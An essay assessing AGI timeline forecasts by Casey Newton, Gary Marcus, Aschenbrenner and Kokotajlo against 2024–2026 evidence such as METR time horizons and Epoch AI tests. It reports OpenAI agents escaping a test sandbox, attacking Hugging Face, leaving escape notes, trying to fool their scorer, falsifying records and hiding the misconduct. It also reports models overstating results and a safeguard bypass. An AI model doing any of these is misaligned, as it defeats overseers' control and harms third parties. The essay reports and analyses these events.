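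Newton's charge was wrong about Marcus. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus answered that scaling had been a driving question of his newsletter since its first post. He had never said that progress had stopped, only that the gains were smaller than between 2020 and 2022. One of his readers added that someone can study the arguments for superintelligence carefully and still find them unpersuasive. The charge fits Marx better. Marx called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" and spent about a sentence on whether the models would keep improving.

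Marcus also challenged Newton to invite him, Ongweso and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane onto *Hard Fork* to argue it out in person.

### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about whether past scaling predicts future scaling, and that month the evidence was mixed. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor describe how the industry lost confidence after three news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Anthropic told TIME that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an audience that "these are not physical laws," which Marcus later quoted in Fortune (2025).

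Both sides could cite o1 as evidence. Its makers had improved it by letting it think longer, which suggested that bigger training runs alone were no longer enough, as Marcus had warned. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that longer thinking was another form of scaling. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests, but said that the computing power used while a model answers had, if anything, made the overall curve steeper. Aschenbrenner had expected something similar and counted longer thinking among the gains he called "unhobbling," so a slowdown in one kind of scaling wasn't enough to refute him.

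Continued scaling doesn't determine when AGI will arrive either. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) thought that if scaling worked, we could expect AI able to automate most cognitive labor "by 2040 (or much sooner)." A reader could therefore have accepted everything Newton said about scaling and still planned for 2040 rather than 2027.

The two sides also disagree about whether usefulness is a sign of approaching AGI. Molly White, in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, found AI tools handy but saw "a yawning gap" between their usefulness and the industry's claims. Max Read, a journalist who discussed Newton's essay in early 2025, agreed that the models had become much more reliable and used them himself to clean up transcripts. But he considers AGI too vague a term to forecast, and he noted that insiders had been whispering about its arrival for years.

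White and Read have the stronger argument here. Evidence supports a short timeline only if it would be less likely under a long one, and hundreds of millions of people would probably have used ChatGPT in 2024 whether AGI was three years away or thirty. Useless tools would have counted heavily against the forecasts, so the tools' usefulness removes an objection. Tests of whether AI can carry out long research projects provide much more direct evidence about the date.

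Newton and Marcus largely agree that society should prepare. Marcus wrote that "if there is even a 5% chance" he was wrong about diminishing returns, preparation should start immediately. He wanted a global treaty and estimated that treaties tend to take a decade. Negotiators would therefore have to begin by 2030 to have one ready even for AI that arrives in 2040.

Taking the forecasts seriously has drawbacks, however. Marx worried that believing in superintelligence leads governments toward rules that suit the industry. Read thought that talk of AGI turns a gradual process into a single deadline that people can only prepare for, and that this urgency mostly helps those who profit from it. People can also use a small probability of disaster to justify almost any expense, so the decision to prepare has to depend on what the preparation costs and whether it would be useful even if the forecasts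 were wrong.

Most of what Newton asked for does well on that test. He and Marcus both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, which would have plenty to do even if AGI were decades away. Research on making models honest would also be useful in that case. A 5 percent chance is enough to justify both, but not nearly enough to justify Aschenbrenner's government project, with trillions of dollars for chips and power, which would be a huge waste if he were wrong about the date.

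## What Newton says about timing, and what has happened since

Newton doesn't appear to have published a date or probability for AGI. In Platformer's December 2024 essay, he said readers had asked him to avoid predictions. He still makes a list of them every December, but each list covers only the next twelve months.

Readers can easily mistake other people's AGI dates for Newton's. In 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review mentioned three journalists together when it introduced an interview with Max Read. Ezra Klein of the Times had sources who expected AGI in two to three years, Roose had warned that most people were underestimating it, and Newton had argued only that skeptics downplay what AI can do.

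### Twelve months at a time

His yearly prediction lists are more cautious than his essays. In Platformer's *14 predictions about 2024*, his boldest prediction about AI progress was that OpenAI would start training GPT-5. In *15 predictions for 2025*, he expected "continuous incremental improvement, but no exponential leaps," because the latest training runs were hitting a wall, and he thought AI agents would mostly disappoint. He published that list in the same month as the essay urging people to plan for a world where the scaling laws hold.

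The two don't conflict, because a person can expect slow progress in one year and still want to prepare for fast progress over the decade. But the remark about a wall is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's steady trend lines, and suggests that Newton wasn't assuming a 2027 timeline himself. His low expectations for agents do agree with "AI 2027," which describes the agents of 2025 as unreliable.

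A year later, in Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026*, Newton graded both predictions as mixed. He wrote that whether there had been exponential leaps "depends on how you define 'exponential,' really." Language models had become much better at drafting his research briefs and checking his copy, and software engineers reported larger gains, but most people's jobs had hardly changed. He considered consumer agents a party trick that took 20 to 30 minutes.

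He predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score near the maximum on coding tests, and that this would affect software engineering dramatically and other work much less. He also predicted that criminals or a hostile state would use a language model in a damaging cyberattack that year, giving safety advocates the concrete evidence they had been seeking.

The jobs prediction was close to the one in "AI 2027", which describes turmoil in the market for junior programmers in late 2026. Early evidence shows a much milder effect in the same direction. Newton wrote in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, from July 2026, that there was clearly no AI jobs crisis yet. He cited payroll data from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8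 percent a year. Across workers of all ages in exposed jobs, the decline was 0.2 percent.

The cyberattack came that same month, though no criminal or government was behind it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI took several days to notice. Newton called the break-in the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

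His first long response, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), was about people who dismissed the news. Reuters had reported that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal controls. When Newton posted about this on the social network Bluesky, he got many angry replies, which he sorted into three arguments.

Some people thought the incident was a marketing stunt. Newton called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had attacked one of its own partners, and law enforcement was involved. Others objected that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. He replied that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the attack showed both to be true of OpenAI. A third group thought the agents were imitating hacker stories in their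 training data. Newton allowed that this might be so, but said that if models act out the science fiction they have read, that is a reason to worry more.

What the three arguments have in common, he wrote, is that they are "invitations to stop thinking about AI."

These are good answers to the anonymous Bluesky users Newton was responding to. As in 2024, he took on the critics who are easiest to beat. Someone like Kapoor, who thinks AI is powerful but will spread slowly, doesn't rely on any of the three arguments and could accept everything Newton wrote about the attack.

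Newton comes closest to making a forecast of his own in the same column. He wrote that a model able to escape its confines would "soon" be capable of much more, though "soon" could mean 2027 or 2032. He also described an "exponential takeoff" in AI's abilities as extremely worrisome.

A month later he had to correct himself. OpenAI had let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate for six days, and they published a 91-page report. Newton (2026) explained in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that he had believed the agents were after the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to get them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, because they expected the scorer to check their methods, though it never did.

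The agents also repeatedly tried to falsify the records of what they had done. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none of them did. The investigators used an OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thought that within six months, agents at the leading companies would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside the company that built them. Newton quoted her at length, but the forecast is hers, and it is about one dangerous ability, not about when AI will match people at most intellectual work. In "AI 2027", the safety team finds the first signs of sabotage in September 2027, about seven months after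 Cotra's date, and the culprit is a superhuman AI researcher. The real agents behaved badly on a large scale while they were much less capable than that.

### Lousy messengers

In early September OpenAI published several worried blog posts, including one by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about AI systems that improve themselves. Newton responded in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026). He called the leading companies "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thought "it would be foolish to ignore them."

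Moments before Newton sent the piece, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

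Newton (2026) admitted in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first, because he was used to Anthropic employees quitting over safety. He also listed the reasons people distrust such warnings. The companies may be advertising how powerful their products are, shifting blame for what those products do, or seeking regulatory capture, which means getting rules written that suit them and hurt their competitors. Newton's columns on AI carry a notice that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

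The marketing charge has some basis. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, because of its hacking ability. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought the announcement fell somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and proper caution, and had heard from people in the industry that the model was useful but "not magical." Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, supported part of the warning. It found that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

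Marketing explains the Hugging Face disclosures less well. A company has little to gain from customers learning that its model attacked a partner for days while nobody was watching, even if it might boast that the model is dangerously clever. Newton considered a subtler marketing explanation, that OpenAI was presenting a security failure as proof of what its models can do, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the risk. By September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and called OpenAI's handling "reckless."

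Hubinger's statement was awkward for Anthropic too, since the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. He had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, before Claude existed, so he can hardly have invented them to sell Claude. But this means that his view, which had changed much less than its audience, was not new evidence in September 2026.

Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. In the July edition of Platformer, Newton's colleague Ella Markianos reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied for restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the two companies' own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied seeking a ban on open models as a category. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. When Nvidia, which sells AI chips, gathered more than 40 organizations to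 promote open models as a security tool, Newton described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

A company can be self-interested and still be right about a danger, so the charge of regulatory capture applies better to the rules it proposes than to its description of the risk. Rules that would restrict the companies giving the warnings deserve less suspicion. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one such rule in a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI. But even a pause might help whoever is ahead when it starts.

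Newton is right that these motives don't justify ignoring the companies, but they are a reason to give little weight to a company's unsupported word and much more to what outsiders can verify. The evidence on Hugging Face can be verified this way because it involves an independent victim and outside investigators. It isn't fully independent, because OpenAI chose to grant access and, as Newton pointed out, no law required it to. None of these warnings supports a date of 2027, and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

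### Eight hours, 27 hours and a year

The forecasters' claims about what AI will be able to do are easier to check. In April 2025, Kokotajlo said on the New York Times podcast that he expected AI to complete METR's eight-hour research tasks on its own within a year or two, or between April 2026 and April 2027.

That has largely come true. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models now usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

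The measure differs somewhat from the one Kokotajlo was talking about. A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes tasks of that length half the time, and an employer would expect an engineer to finish a day's work more often than that. METR also used tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, while much research has no known answer to check against.

Kokotajlo now seems to have overestimated such an AI when he suggested it might already be the superhuman coder. Models have since passed the eight-hour mark, but engineers still supervise them.

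He put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 50 percent, and there is still a year to go. METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, gives a rough idea of how far away that is. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 350 hours by the end of 2027, or roughly two months of full-time work. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028. "AI 2027" sets an even higher bar for March 2027, with tasks several years long done at 80 percent reliability.

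The models are improving about as fast as Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, since they started from a recent trend of time horizons doubling every four months. But they also assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, and their March 2027 date requires much more acceleration than METR has measured. They acknowledged that a superhuman coder might not need a time horizon of years.

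Companies' own figures are closer to the scenario's subject, which is AI doing AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Newton's advice about flawed messengers applies here.

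A share of the work also differs from the measures in "AI 2027," where a superhuman coder handles all of the coding and the later forecast depends on how much faster research goes. If Claude took over the easiest quarter of the work first, the rest could take much longer. Aschenbrenner had made the same point about the last tenth of a researcher's job.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave two models a harder task, asking them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

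This was a single problem, and models have often solved problems that models failed a year earlier. But it is the best evidence so far for the doubt David Autor raised on the podcast, that strengthening one part of thinking might not supply the missing parts. In the terms of "AI 2027," the models have become very good at running experiments but still lack research taste. The scenario allows five months, from March to August 2027, for AI to go from superhuman coding to superhuman research. If taste improves more slowly than coding, the schedule will slip at this step.

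Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reviewed 2026's evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks. He lists the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd, such as a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

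### The forecasters' new dates

Kokotajlo soon moved his own date back. In May 2025, six weeks after "AI 2027" came out, he told the columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that his guess was now "more like 2028 instead of 2027." By September 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, his median was 2029.

That is a delay of about two years within six months, which is large for a scenario plotted month by month but small compared with its margin of error. A median of 2029 also leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date. The introduction to the interview doesn't specify a milestone for the 2029 figure, so it can't be compared directly with the 50 percent chance he gave of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

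He hasn't become a skeptic, judging by the New York Times notes on his June 2026 appearance with Kapoor. He and his colleagues have since written a follow-up called "AI 2040: Plan A," which he discussed on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. In it, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to avoid a race. The scenario tests a policy proposal, so the year in its title isn't a revised forecast.

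Marcus also committed himself to a date, writing in his predictions for 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 part looks safe under any definition that requires AI to do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, and METR's figures for the following year are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. But anyone can check his AGI forecast at the end of 2027, while Newton, who accused the skeptics of lacking curiosity about where scaling leads, hasn't made a forecast that could be proven wrong.

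### "Situational Awareness" after two and a half years

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that AI could fully do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. There is a year left, and judging by the evidence from Anthropic and Epoch AI, AI cannot do this yet.

He predicted the change from chatbots to agents well. In mid-2024 models could stay on track for only minutes, and they now do a day's work or more on METR's tasks. In a grim confirmation of his prediction, the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the labor and set up message boards to coordinate. The shortage of training text, which he considered the most likely obstacle, hasn't stopped progress.

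Aschenbrenner also wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. METR's comparison of models with skilled people supports this for coding problems with clear answers. The claim is much more doubtful for ordinary office work, because models struggle with messy tasks and employment has changed little.

"Situational Awareness" predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and of its forecasts this one has fared worst so far. It was right that Washington would start to treat AI as a matter of national security. In June 2026, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Trump administration put export controls on that model and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. But the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, and the models went back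 on sale. The labs are still rivals, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public rather than moving its researchers to a secure government site.
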